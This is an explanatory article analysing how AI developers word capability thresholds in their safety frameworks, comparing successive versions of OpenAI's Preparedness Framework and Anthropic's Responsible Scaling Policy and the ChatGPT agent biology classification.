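# Undefined and qualitative terms in AI capability thresholds

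## What a capability threshold is and which of its words need defining

A capability threshold is a described level of ability in an AI model at which the model's developer has promised to add safeguards or to stop. Developers set these thresholds in safety frameworks, which are published policies that list the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and the steps it will take when one appears. The capabilities are usually helping with biological weapons, automating cyberattacks and automating AI research. Twelve companies had published a safety framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. Nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds.

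Most capability thresholds are written in words rather than numbers, though METR named xAI and Magic as exceptions that rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks. Other developers' thresholds are typically reached when a model gives "significant" or "meaningful" help to a certain kind of person, and the developer decides whether a particular model has reached them.

### Origin of the practice

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, first suggested that developers decide in advance which safeguards each level of capability requires. Anthropic (2023) adopted the idea in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023. In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit that autumn, Anthropic described itself as the first major AI company to publish such a policy. It modelled its "AI safety levels" loosely on the US government's biosafety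 levels for handling dangerous organisms. It noted that the analogy is limited because AI developers have to describe models that nobody has built, while the top biosafety levels cover existing pathogens. This difficulty probably explains some of the loose wording in later frameworks.

The essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, whose author worked on the idea of such policies with METR in 2023, says one of their aims was to create "forcing functions". If a company has declared in writing that a model with ability X is unsafe to train without protection Y, its staff have a reason to hurry with Y. This works only if the staff can tell when a model has X.

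OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) on 18 December, three months after Anthropic's policy. The framework graded four categories of risk as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI would deploy only models rated medium or below with safeguards in place, and would continue developing only those rated high or below. It described the lines between the levels as speculative.

The practice spread at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, where sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would count as "intolerable" unless mitigated. In the extreme, a company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the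 risks below its thresholds. The companies kept the choice of thresholds largely for themselves, with input from governments "as appropriate". But they agreed that it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has breached a threshold, which affects how thresholds can be worded. At the same summit, 27 countries promised to develop shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

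Thresholds have since entered law and regulatory guidance. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes their thresholds, and to comply with it. Signatories of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining risk tiers that are "measurable".

### From threshold to safeguard

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its report *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* describes an "if-then" structure, in which the developer must apply a particular safeguard if a model shows a particular ability.

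In 2023, Anthropic said it would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better methods) and also every three months. It designed the tests to trigger at a level of ability somewhat below the dangerous one. If a model triggered a test and the security measures for the next level were ready, training could continue with those measures in effect. If they were not ready, Anthropic would pause training and examine whether the test had been too cautious. If so, it would replace the test. If the model really was close to the dangerous level of ability, the pause would last until Anthropic had defined the next level and put its security measures in place.

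OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, has only two grades, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release and tighter security during development. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI committed to halting further development until it had specified those safeguards. To decide whether a model has reached a grade, OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with an "indicative" score set beforehand. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders, which can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper study. The group bases its finding on the scores and on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Each threshold therefore has both a written description and indicative scores, and someone at OpenAI has to decide that reaching the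 scores means meeting the description.

After a model crosses a threshold, developers ask whether their safeguards are good enough to proceed. They also use degree terms here, meaning words that set how much is enough. OpenAI, for example, asks whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes Anthropic's old policy as pairing each capability level with the protections Anthropic would need to keep risk acceptable. The 2026 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* instead lists the capability thresholds in a table of recommendations for the whole industry, but they are still sentences that readers have to interpret.

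### Compute, risk and outcome thresholds

Besides capability thresholds, developers and regulators can use compute thresholds, which are based on the amount of computation used to train a model. *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating point operations. Training compute is easy to check, but it is an indirect measure of risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that better algorithms can produce a risky model with less computation, while a large model may be harmless. Experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) widely agreed that nobody should judge a model's risk by training compute alone.

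A risk threshold sets a limit on the estimated probability and size of harm. Aviation regulators set one when they cap the chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. They can calculate that chance from accident records and well-understood failure modes, which AI developers don't have.

An outcome threshold starts from a list of catastrophes and the scenarios that lead to them. The developer then assesses whether its model would make one of those scenarios possible. Meta's February 2025 framework is the main example.

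Capability thresholds became the most common type because they seemed a workable compromise between compute thresholds and risk thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum argues that capability is closer to harm than compute is, and easier for developers to measure than risk. The second claim holds only to the extent that the threshold's wording specifies what to measure.

### The five variables of a threshold sentence

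A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives "novice" actors "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools available in 2021, that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. Applying this threshold requires definitions of "novice" and "meaningful counterfactual assistance".

The degree of help is how much difference the model has to make. OpenAI requires the help to be "meaningful" and "counterfactual", and the second term counts only help that the person would not have had otherwise. Other companies write "significant" or "material". An experiment can estimate the size of the difference, but it cannot determine how large the difference must be to count as "meaningful", "significant" or "material".

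The actor is the person the model helps. OpenAI uses "novice" to mean anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Microsoft distinguishes low-skilled actors, medium-skilled actors with a science or engineering education, and doctoral-level experts, and sets different thresholds for them.

The baseline, meaning the situation with which the developer compares the model's help, also needs defining. OpenAI fixed its baseline at 2021, before the current generation of chatbots. Microsoft compares a new model with whatever is available now, including models that anyone can download. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a fixed baseline is consistent, but it may hold one company back after less careful rivals have released similar models. A moving baseline allows what the Forum calls "risk creep", in which each new model adds only a little to the last and none crosses the threshold, but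 the total risk keeps growing.

The harmful outcome is what the actor achieves. OpenAI's threshold covers only creating a threat, while Microsoft's High threshold covers both developing and delivering one. A model that helped with production but not dispersal could therefore meet OpenAI's threshold and not Microsoft's.

Reliability is how often the help has to work. OpenAI wrote that the assistance "enables" novices but gave no success rate, so it is unclear whether enabling one novice in a hundred would be enough. The omission matters because reliability can decide a model's level. Anthropic's 2023 policy placed a model at the lower of two levels if it could supply weapons information that a search engine couldn't find, but too unreliably to be of practical use. For autonomous replication, the ability of a model to copy itself and keep running, the same policy specified a 50% aggregate success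 rate on a list of tasks.

A hypothetical example shows how much the result depends on each variable. Suppose a developer sets this threshold: "The model at least doubles the share of biology undergraduates who complete a set laboratory protocol at least once in five attempts, compared with undergraduates who have only a search engine." Suppose also that, in a trial, 10% of the students succeed with the search engine and 25% with the model, so the model has crossed the threshold. In the table, one variable changes at a time while the model stays the same.

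| Wording | Success without the model | Success with the model | Ratio | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 10% | 25% | 2.5 | Crossed |
| Degree: "at least triples" | 10% | 25% | 2.5 | Not crossed |
| Actor: doctoral biologists | 60% | 75% | 1.25 | Not crossed |
| Baseline: all tools available today, including other AI models | 20% | 25% | 1.25 | Not crossed |
| Outcome: complete the protocol and scale up the product | 2% | 3% | 1.5 | Not crossed |
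| Reliability: at least four times in five attempts | 4% | 6% | 1.5 | Not crossed |

Each of the five edits looks like a change in wording, but any one of them reverses the verdict. If a developer leaves a variable unspecified in the published text, it has to specify it later, when it already has the model's results.

### Vague words, ambiguous phrases and missing elements

Critics tend to call all unsettled wording vague. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the beta version of the framework "very vague" and also asked for it to be fleshed out. Vagueness and missing detail are separate problems that need different fixes.

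A vague word has no sharp boundary. People can agree on what "meaningful uplift" means, and agree that a model that walks a beginner through every step provides it and a model that gives no help does not, but still disagree about the models in between. Specifying a cut-off or giving worked examples of borderline cases fixes this.

An ambiguous phrase has two readings, each of which may be precise. In 2023 Anthropic measured the increase in risk against "today's baseline", with search engines and textbooks as examples. "Today" could mean the day of the policy or the day of the test. In a footnote, Anthropic allowed that a model might later drop a level if dangerous information became easier to find (though other companies' language models would not count), which favours the day of the test. But the Frontier Model Forum reports that a later version of the policy fixed the baseline at 2023.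 Adding a number does not remove the ambiguity, because "20% above today's baseline" has the same two readings, and the author still has to choose one.

A threshold has a missing element when its wording leaves out a variable, such as the actor, the baseline or the success rate. METR's comparison quotes a threshold from the Emirati company G42 that omits all three: "an AI's capabilities could facilitate biological security threats". G42 specifies an actor elsewhere, a person with only introductory biology experience, but METR's excerpts show no baseline. Such gaps are easy to overlook because readers fill them with their own assumptions and don't notice that other readers have assumed something different.

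One sentence can have more than one of these defects. In OpenAI's biological threshold "meaningful" is vague and the success rate is missing.

Uncertain evidence is a separate problem from undefined terms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* concedes that the company's pre-set capability levels proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", but it mainly attributes this to testing. Models had clearly come near the thresholds, and the available evaluations could not show whether they had passed them. Better wording would not have solved that problem. Nor can better tests settle which baseline an author had in mind.

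People disagree about how precise the wording should be. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) proposed a demanding standard, under which "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had met a threshold. It also acknowledges that evaluation science was too young for any set of predefined tests to catch every identified risk reliably, and it allows expert forecasts and unexpected findings as further evidence. Microsoft similarly defends its qualitative thresholds as a source of flexibility while understanding is still developing. Flexibility is a fair reason to leave some words vague, but a much weaker reason to leave a phrase ambiguous or omit a baseline, since a developer can stay flexible about borderline cases and still tell readers which year's internet it is using for comparison.

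### Who interprets the threshold

The wording of a threshold matters more because the company that applies it has a stake in the result. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership approves or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. If the finding is that a model has crossed the threshold, OpenAI bears the cost of safeguards, security work and delayed releases. Anthropic expected in 2023 that its next level would require "substantial effort, investment, and planning", and it committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause in training. When the wording is vague, a company acting in good faith can choose the less expensive interpretation and have a reasonable argument for it. More precise wording limits how much these costs can influence the decision.

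Developers sometimes choose the stricter reading of an unclear threshold. Anthropic reports that when it could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold, it applied the safeguards anyway. It also reports that this uncertainty left it with only a "weak external case" for asking the rest of the industry to act.

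## OpenAI's biological threshold and the words "meaningful" and "novice"

OpenAI published a threshold for biological and chemical weapons in the December 2023 beta of its Preparedness Framework and reworded it in version 2, in April 2025. Three months later it had to decide whether a new product, ChatGPT agent, had reached the reworded threshold. It added the safeguards without deciding. (OpenAI rewrote the framework again in 2026.)

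### The 2023 and 2025 wording

The beta also covered nuclear and radiological weapons. In version 2, OpenAI moved these to a list of research topics, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. The table shows what a model had to do to reach each level.

| Level | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Give information about as useful as textbooks and search engines | No such level |
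| Medium | Give "meaningfully improved assistance" that helps existing experts create a known threat | No such level |
| High | Enable an expert to develop a novel threat, OR give "meaningfully improved assistance" that enables anyone with "basic training in a relevant field" to create a threat | Give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables "novice" actors to create a known threat |
| Critical | Enable an expert to develop a "highly dangerous" novel threat, OR enable anyone at all to create a known threat, OR make a regulated or novel threat without human intervention when connected to equipment | Enable an expert to develop a "highly dangerous" novel threat, OR make a regulated or novel threat without human intervention when connected to equipment |

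Under the beta, a model reached High or Critical by meeting any one of the alternative criteria for that level. Version 2 has fewer alternatives, and its High threshold no longer includes helping an expert develop a novel threat. OpenAI had argued in 2023 that even a weak novel threat was a leading indicator of catastrophic ones, against which vaccines and other defences are much weaker or do not exist. A model that helped an expert design a new but weak pathogen would have been High under the beta, but it meets neither threshold in version 2.

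In version 2, OpenAI removed from the Critical threshold a model that enables anyone, even someone with no training, to create a known threat. Such a model would presumably still be High, because a model that can help untrained people can also help people with some training. But the consequences are lighter, since OpenAI must halt development only if a model is Critical.

### What version 2 defines and leaves open

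OpenAI gave no number for "meaningful" and no example of help that would or would not qualify. Its general description of High refers to capabilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", which explains "meaningful" with another term of degree, "significantly". OpenAI had already used a number in the beta's cybersecurity table, where a model reached Medium if it made attackers more productive by a set amount, such as ">2x time saved". Neither version gives a similar number for biology.

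OpenAI's definition of a novice became less specific between the beta and version 2. The beta gave "introductory undergraduate biology course" as an example of basic training, which an evaluator could have used to recruit people for a trial. In version 2, OpenAI wrote only "basic relevant technical background". This could mean a first-year biology student, a laboratory technician or a chemical engineer, who would probably get very different results. It is also unclear whether "basic" is a minimum or describes the whole group. If it is a minimum, a doctoral student also counts as a novice, and a model could cross the threshold by helping only doctoral students. OpenAI did not define "expert", the term used in the Critical row.

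In the beta's Low row, OpenAI's baseline for comparing the model was "existing resources", which change every year. Version 2 changed the baseline to the tools available in 2021. The same year appears in OpenAI's criteria for choosing which risks to track, one of which is that people could not already cause the outcome without frontier AI. The 2021 baseline is hard to reproduce in an experiment because a control group that uses a search engine in 2025 will search that year's web, including text written by AI models.

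OpenAI made its definition of severe harm more precise but did not connect it to the High threshold. The beta described catastrophic risk as hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or the death of or severe harm to "many individuals". A footnote in version 2 defines severe harm as the same amount of damage, or the death or grave injury of thousands of people. But the High row mentions only "known biological or chemical threats", so it is unclear whether a known agent that could never harm thousands would count.

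OpenAI illustrates "highly dangerous", in the Critical row, with a new agent comparable to those in Class A, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's group for the most serious potential bioterror agents. It mentions high mortality, ease of transmission and possibly millions of deaths. The example gives evaluators a reference point for biological agents, although OpenAI does not say how close the comparison has to be. OpenAI gives no equivalent for chemical weapons. It also chose to use its biological tests as indicators for the whole category, so a model with unusual ability in chemistry alone might go unnoticed.

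Neither version states how often the help has to work, but the beta came closer because it included a mock scorecard with a design for an uplift trial. Biologists with doctorates and undergraduates with some biology coursework would write instructions for developing an agent from the less serious Class B. Some would have only a search engine, and others would also have a GPT model. The evaluator would then compare success rates, including the accuracy and completeness of the instructions. OpenAI labelled the scorecard illustrative and wrote "X%" in place of results. The design still specified the actor, baseline, task and measure, and mainly left open how large a difference would matter.

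Version 2 has no such design and mentions laboratory studies only as one kind of deeper research OpenAI might commission. It gives more detail on testing the model itself. Evaluators use a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best supporting software available, and question it on five stages of making a biological weapon, from the first idea to release. These tests can show what a model knows, but a threshold about enabling novices also depends on what novices can do with the answers.

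### The removal of Low and Medium

OpenAI wrote that it dropped the Low and Medium levels because they "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". Its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), described the two remaining levels as "clear thresholds", each tied to specific commitments.

In the beta, Medium was the upper limit for deployment. OpenAI checked whether a model was within the limit by rerunning the capability tests with the safeguards in place. In version 2 it called that method flawed and decided to assess each safeguard separately. There is a good case for the change, since a model that refuses test questions may still answer someone who knows how to get around the refusals. But deployment used to depend on a described level of ability, and it now depends on OpenAI's judgement that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

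In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought that this requirement was mostly the same in practice as reducing the risk to Medium, although he doubted that the safeguards would achieve it. He missed the lower levels because the four-level scale had let him place a model and argue about the placement. He had guessed, for example, that GPT-4 Turbo was between Low and Medium for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. The levels also gave readers a single chart of where each model stood.

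Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) are more critical in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. They argue that by removing the lower levels, OpenAI "encourages" the deployment of models with Medium capabilities for severe harm. They cite o1, which OpenAI released after rating it Medium for biological and chemical risk. But o1 came out under the beta framework, which already allowed the release of Medium models, so the 2025 change gave OpenAI no new permission here. The change did remove the category OpenAI had used to tell the public that a model could meaningfully help experts create known weapons. Under version 2, a model can have that ability without reaching any level.

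### OpenAI's reasons and the critics' objections

OpenAI gave four reasons for the rewrite. It expected to need safeguards soon, after a period when its models were too weak to pose severe risks. It was releasing models more often and needed automated tests that could keep up. It wanted to share its thinking with a growing number of other developers. It had also learned from a year of using the framework. These reasons explain the new structure, but not why OpenAI removed the biology course example or the two ways to reach a level. Those edits are also missing from the change log in version 2, which Mowshowitz had warned readers was incomplete.

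Mowshowitz nevertheless liked the new biological thresholds, which he said had been "strengthened" and made more sense. The thresholds are easier to follow, and the 2021 baseline is an improvement, but "strengthened" is harder to defend because a model now has fewer ways to reach each level. His stronger complaint was that the framework contains no specifics about the tests. He accepted that OpenAI would not want to commit to tests it expected to replace, but he wanted to know what the current ones were, why OpenAI had chosen them and what they might miss. Without that information, he said, the framework was a "trust us" document that the company's leadership could reinterpret or rewrite.

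Coggins and colleagues examined this discretion in more detail using affordance analysis, a method from psychology and design that studies which actions an object makes possible and for whom. They classified the framework's provisions by strength. A "demand" cannot be worked around, a "request" can, and "allow" is neutral. They found requests to evaluate some risks but no demands. The chief executive or a delegate appoints the Safety Advisory Group's members, can reject its recommendations, and can make decisions without it. The board may reverse these decisions, but the researchers classify its oversight as a request too.

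Under the biological threshold, if the advisory group found that a model's help to novices was "meaningful" and the chief executive disagreed, no definition in the framework would show which of them was right. The researchers also make the broader claim that the framework guarantees nothing, partly because it is materially only a PDF file. That would be true of almost any policy, however precise, and the argument is weaker because California's Senate Bill 53 legally requires the company to comply. The company still decides what "meaningful" means, however. The researchers studied only this framework, so their results do not show whether OpenAI leaves more to discretion than other developers do.

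### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI predicted in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 2025) that its upcoming models would reach the High level in biology. It placed its then-current model, o3, below that level. It acknowledged that its assessments relied on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon.

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out long research tasks, on 17 July 2025. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High capability in biology as a precaution. It was the first OpenAI product to receive this classification.

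| Test | Comparison | Result for ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on the five stages of making a biological threat | o3 with web browsing | Both above 20% at every stage |
| 350 questions on troubleshooting virology experiments | Average human score of 40% | Above the human average, but no higher than earlier models |
| 108 questions on errors in laboratory protocols | 19 scientists with doctorates, median score 42% | Highest of the models, but below the median scientist |
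| Multiple-choice questions on unwritten laboratory know-how | 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile, 80% for the expert consensus | Between the two scores |
| Ten literature-search questions, chosen by the biosecurity group SecureBio because o3 usually failed them | o3, average of 1.5 correct | 4 correct |
| Three to five hours of use by each of seven biosecurity experts | Other models and resources the experts knew | Average success rating of about 7.7 out of 10 |

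Every test in the table measured the model's answers or collected experts' opinions. None had novices attempt a task with and without the model, although OpenAI had said in June that it was investing in laboratory studies of that kind. The tests compared the model with o3, scientists and other current resources, but never with the tools of 2021. The results show that the model knew a lot of relevant biology and was better than o3 at finding obscure information, but they do not measure the counterfactual help to novices that the threshold describes.

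The seven experts came closest to addressing it. They thought the model could significantly help users, particularly graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience, but that an inexperienced user, such as an undergraduate with some biology, would still need practical skills and judgement. They were more worried about a resourceful novice who kept trying, but they also found errors that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of dollars. This evidence leans against a crossing if "novice" means the undergraduate in the beta's example, and towards one if it includes a graduate student who is new to virology. The framework also has no success rate for judging help that is expert on some points and badly wrong on others.

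OpenAI already considered its earlier models to be "on the cusp" of High, and it based its decision on the argument that a series of small improvements could move a model past the threshold even if each looked minor. The fixed 2021 baseline makes this argument possible because all progress since then counts. But OpenAI did not say how close a model must be to the threshold to count as on the cusp. The new model was no better than its predecessors on the virology questions, and SecureBio rated it about equal to o3 on tasks that did not benefit from searching many sources. It was better at research, but no published score shows why that was enough to classify it differently from o3.

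The system card also words the threshold differently from the framework. OpenAI described its "defined threshold" as meaningfully helping a novice "to create severe biological harm", whereas the framework refers to creating known threats. Taken literally, the system card's version is harder to meet, since a person might produce a dangerous agent without being able to release it effectively. A lack of definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm therefore does not show whether it met the framework's threshold.

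Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, defended the decision in public without claiming that the model had crossed the threshold. *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that the idea that models only repeat what a search engine can find is "definitely not true today". He also said that OpenAI could not be sure the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but that releasing it without strong safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

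In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, praised the decision as a precautionary approach that other developers could follow. The decision was a reasonable response to uncertainty, since waiting for proof could mean releasing a dangerous model without protection. But it let OpenAI avoid saying what "meaningful" requires. OpenAI then used almost the same wording for gpt-5-thinking, one of its GPT-5 models, saying it had no definitive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold but applying the safeguards anyway. The framework does not require this caution. Under it, the advisory group may find that a model has not crossed the threshold if its automated test scores stay below preset levels, and a company under more commercial pressure could cite the same lack of definitive evidence as a reason to release a model without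 the extra safeguards.

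## Anthropic's chemical and biological weapons thresholds from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, and it rewrote its weapons thresholds in four of them (2.0, 2.1, 3.0 and 3.3). The latest version in Anthropic's changelog, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 with no listed changes to those thresholds.

Version 3.4 contains two such thresholds, which Anthropic calls CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. A model reaches CB-1 if it significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain known chemical or biological weapons and deploy them. CB-2 covers novel weapons, and a model reaches it if it can replace rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

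### The first definitions

In version 1.0, an AI safety level described both a class of models and the safeguards those models needed. Anthropic measured the added risk against "today's baseline", an ambiguous phrase.

In version 2.0, published in October 2024, Anthropic separated abilities from safeguards and wrote a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reached the threshold if it could "significantly help" individuals or groups with "basic technical backgrounds" to create or obtain these weapons and deploy them. The main text gave an undergraduate STEM degree as an example of such a background.

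In an appendix, Anthropic said it would make the assessment by comparing what attackers could achieve with full access to the model and what they could achieve with "2023-level online resources". It assumed that the attackers had funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start. These details make the threshold much easier to apply, because someone designing an experiment knows whom to recruit, how long to give them and what the control group may use. The assumption about expertise also narrows the range of attackers, since a software engineer and a microbiologist can both have STEM degrees, but the microbiologist already knows how to grow bacteria.

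Anthropic still did not specify whether "online resources" included the chatbots that people could already use in 2023, what success rate it had in mind, or how large a difference "significantly" meant. In a footnote, it said it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" and that it kept a private list of weapons capabilities that would lead it to add stronger protections. It planned to share the list with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum. Keeping the list secret is reasonable, since it could show an attacker which kinds of help matter most, but secrecy prevents the public from checking Anthropic's decisions against it. In another footnote, Anthropic acknowledged that the comparison with 2023 was hard to make in practice.

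The main text and the appendix also differed. In the main text, the model had to help people create or obtain weapons *and* deploy them, while in the appendix it was enough to help with obtaining, producing *or* deploying them. A model that could help someone make an agent but not spread it would therefore meet only the appendix's version. The announcement, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, used a third wording, "meaningfully assist". Anthropic probably meant the same thing each time. Under version 2.0, the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, would decide what any accidentally ambiguous text meant, and Anthropic would aim to clarify it in the next update. But the mismatch between "and" and "or" remained in version 2.2, seven months later.

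Version 2.0 also made these gaps less dangerous by requiring Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was "sufficiently below" it. Anthropic could therefore add safeguards without deciding exactly how much help was "significant". It did so in May 2025, when it activated its stricter "ASL-3" protections for Claude Opus 4 despite being unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold, as gentic.news recounts in *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk*. OpenAI made a similar choice for ChatGPT agent two months later, though its policy, unlike Anthropic's, did not require this caution. However, "sufficiently" is also a matter of degree, so Anthropic still had to judge how far below the threshold was far enough.

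### A second threshold for expert teams

Anthropic added a higher threshold in version 2.1, in March 2025, and named the two thresholds CBRN-3 and CBRN-4. A model reached CBRN-4 if it could "substantially uplift" the weapons development of moderately resourced state programmes that already had expert teams. Anthropic listed three ways a model could do this: designing novel weapons, substantially accelerating existing processes, or dramatically reducing technical barriers. Version 2.2, in May, changed only the security rules.

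The main text did not define "substantially", "moderately resourced" or "dramatic". The appendix was more concrete, describing the uplift as enabling a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. This gives both a starting point and an end point, although "approximate" is vague and the description covers only biology. It is also hard to reconcile with the main text, because a state programme with "relevant expert teams" would presumably employ people more senior than new PhDs.

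### What Anthropic removed in version 3.0

Version 3.0, in February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the thresholds, divided chemical and biological weapons into known and novel ones, and removed the appendix of detailed definitions. The table shows how the threshold for known weapons changed.

| Variable | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 | Versions 3.0 to 3.4 |
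|---|---|---|
| Degree of help | "Significantly", undefined | "Significantly", undefined |
| Actor | Basic technical background, with the STEM degree as an example (main text), and no specialised expertise at the start (appendix) | Basic technical background, with the same example (main text) |
| Baseline | Online resources of 2023 (appendix) | None given |
| Time and money | Up to one year, with funding (appendix) | None given |
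| Weapons | Any chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| Reliability | None given | None given |

Anthropic kept only one definition, which was in the main text, and removed everything in the appendix. It now describes its threat models (the specific ways a model might contribute to harm) in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. It can set a baseline or time limit in those reports, but they are easier to change than a policy that needs board approval.

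The new condition about catastrophic damages is sensible because it excludes crude poisons, which are also chemical weapons, but Anthropic did not say how much damage is catastrophic. A footnote elsewhere in version 3.0 describes "catastrophic risk" as the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. If "catastrophic" has the same meaning in the threshold, a nerve agent that could kill several thousand people would not qualify. Anthropic probably does not intend this, because a threshold that strict would exclude most chemical weapons.

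The consequences of crossing a threshold also changed. Under version 2.2, Anthropic expected a model above CBRN-4 to need ASL-4, a stricter set of safeguards that it had yet to specify. Under version 3.0, if a model crosses the novel-weapons threshold, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses and give policymakers recommendations on detecting such threats. Only its recommendations for the industry as a whole call for security "roughly in line with" SL4, the second-highest level on a scale from the research organisation RAND. A crossing therefore requires less of Anthropic than it might have under the old policy. That reduces the temptation to interpret the threshold leniently, but the public also learns less from a finding that a model has crossed it.

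Anthropic also dropped its rule that a model counted as over the threshold unless Anthropic could show otherwise. Its Risk Reports must instead discuss whether Anthropic believes it has crossed a threshold. The policy still calls for a "strong argument" from developers that people will not cause catastrophes with their models, but that argument is about overall risk, including safeguards, rather than the model's ability.

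### Anthropic's account of the ambiguity

Anthropic originally hoped that its thresholds would create agreement about risk. When it announced version 3.0, it said it had expected to add its own safeguards once a model could support the production of a biological weapon from start to finish, and to use the evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. It reported that the ambiguity of the thresholds had mostly prevented this.

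Anthropic gave biology as an example of a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing was not strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time the trial ended.

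In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the amount of risk had proved "very unclear", especially in biology, but objected to Anthropic's remedy. He argued that Anthropic had broken promises other people had relied on, which would make it harder for companies and governments to trust each other, though he credited the company with announcing the change in advance.

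The tests were inadequate, and Anthropic also admitted in version 2.0 that it was unsure where to put the threshold. Version 3.0 did not settle this, and it made the known-weapons threshold less definite by removing the baseline and the time limit. Anthropic presented the looser approach as deliberate flexibility. It acknowledged that developers might have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and suggested that third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate.

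### The revision of CB-2

The novel-weapons threshold in version 3.0 lasted three months. A model would reach it by significantly helping "threat actors" to create or obtain and deploy weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of catastrophes such as COVID-19. The word "novel" appeared only in the heading, so the text, read literally, covered a known agent that could do enough damage and excluded a new one that could do only as much harm as COVID-19. The policy again left "significantly" undefined, and it gave a "moderately resourced" team with expert support as an example of a threat actor without specifying how much money or expertise that meant.

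Anthropic replaced this text in version 3.3, on 26 May 2026. The only reason it gave in its public changelog was that the new threshold would "better track the threat model of concern". The table compares the successive texts.

| Variable | CBRN-4, versions 2.1 and 2.2 | Novel weapons, versions 3.0 to 3.2 | CB-2, versions 3.3 and 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of help | "Substantially uplift" | "Significantly help" | "Functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise |
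| Actor | Moderately resourced state programmes; a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists (appendix) | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes (footnote) |
| Baseline | None of its own | None given | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 (footnote) |
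| Outcome | Approximating a world-class state bioweapons team (appendix) | Weapons that could do damage "far beyond" COVID-19 | Designing and deploying a weapon with consequences comparable to or worse than COVID-19 (footnote) |

Anthropic also says that the experts whom the model would have to replace belong to a "small number" of world-leading specialists, and a footnote gives "hundreds" as an example. The work has to run "end-to-end", from designing the agent through testing and formulation to spreading it, with each stage included "as relevant". The new text is much more specific than either of its predecessors. It restores a 2023 baseline and makes clear, as version 2.0 did not, that the comparison includes the chatbots of 2023. CB-1 still has no baseline.

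Anthropic described the change as a clarification. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, it said it believed its earlier arguments that models had not crossed the old threshold would also apply to the new one. ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' published terms, quotes this statement in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* and points out that Anthropic made the judgement by itself and that outside reviewers might disagree.

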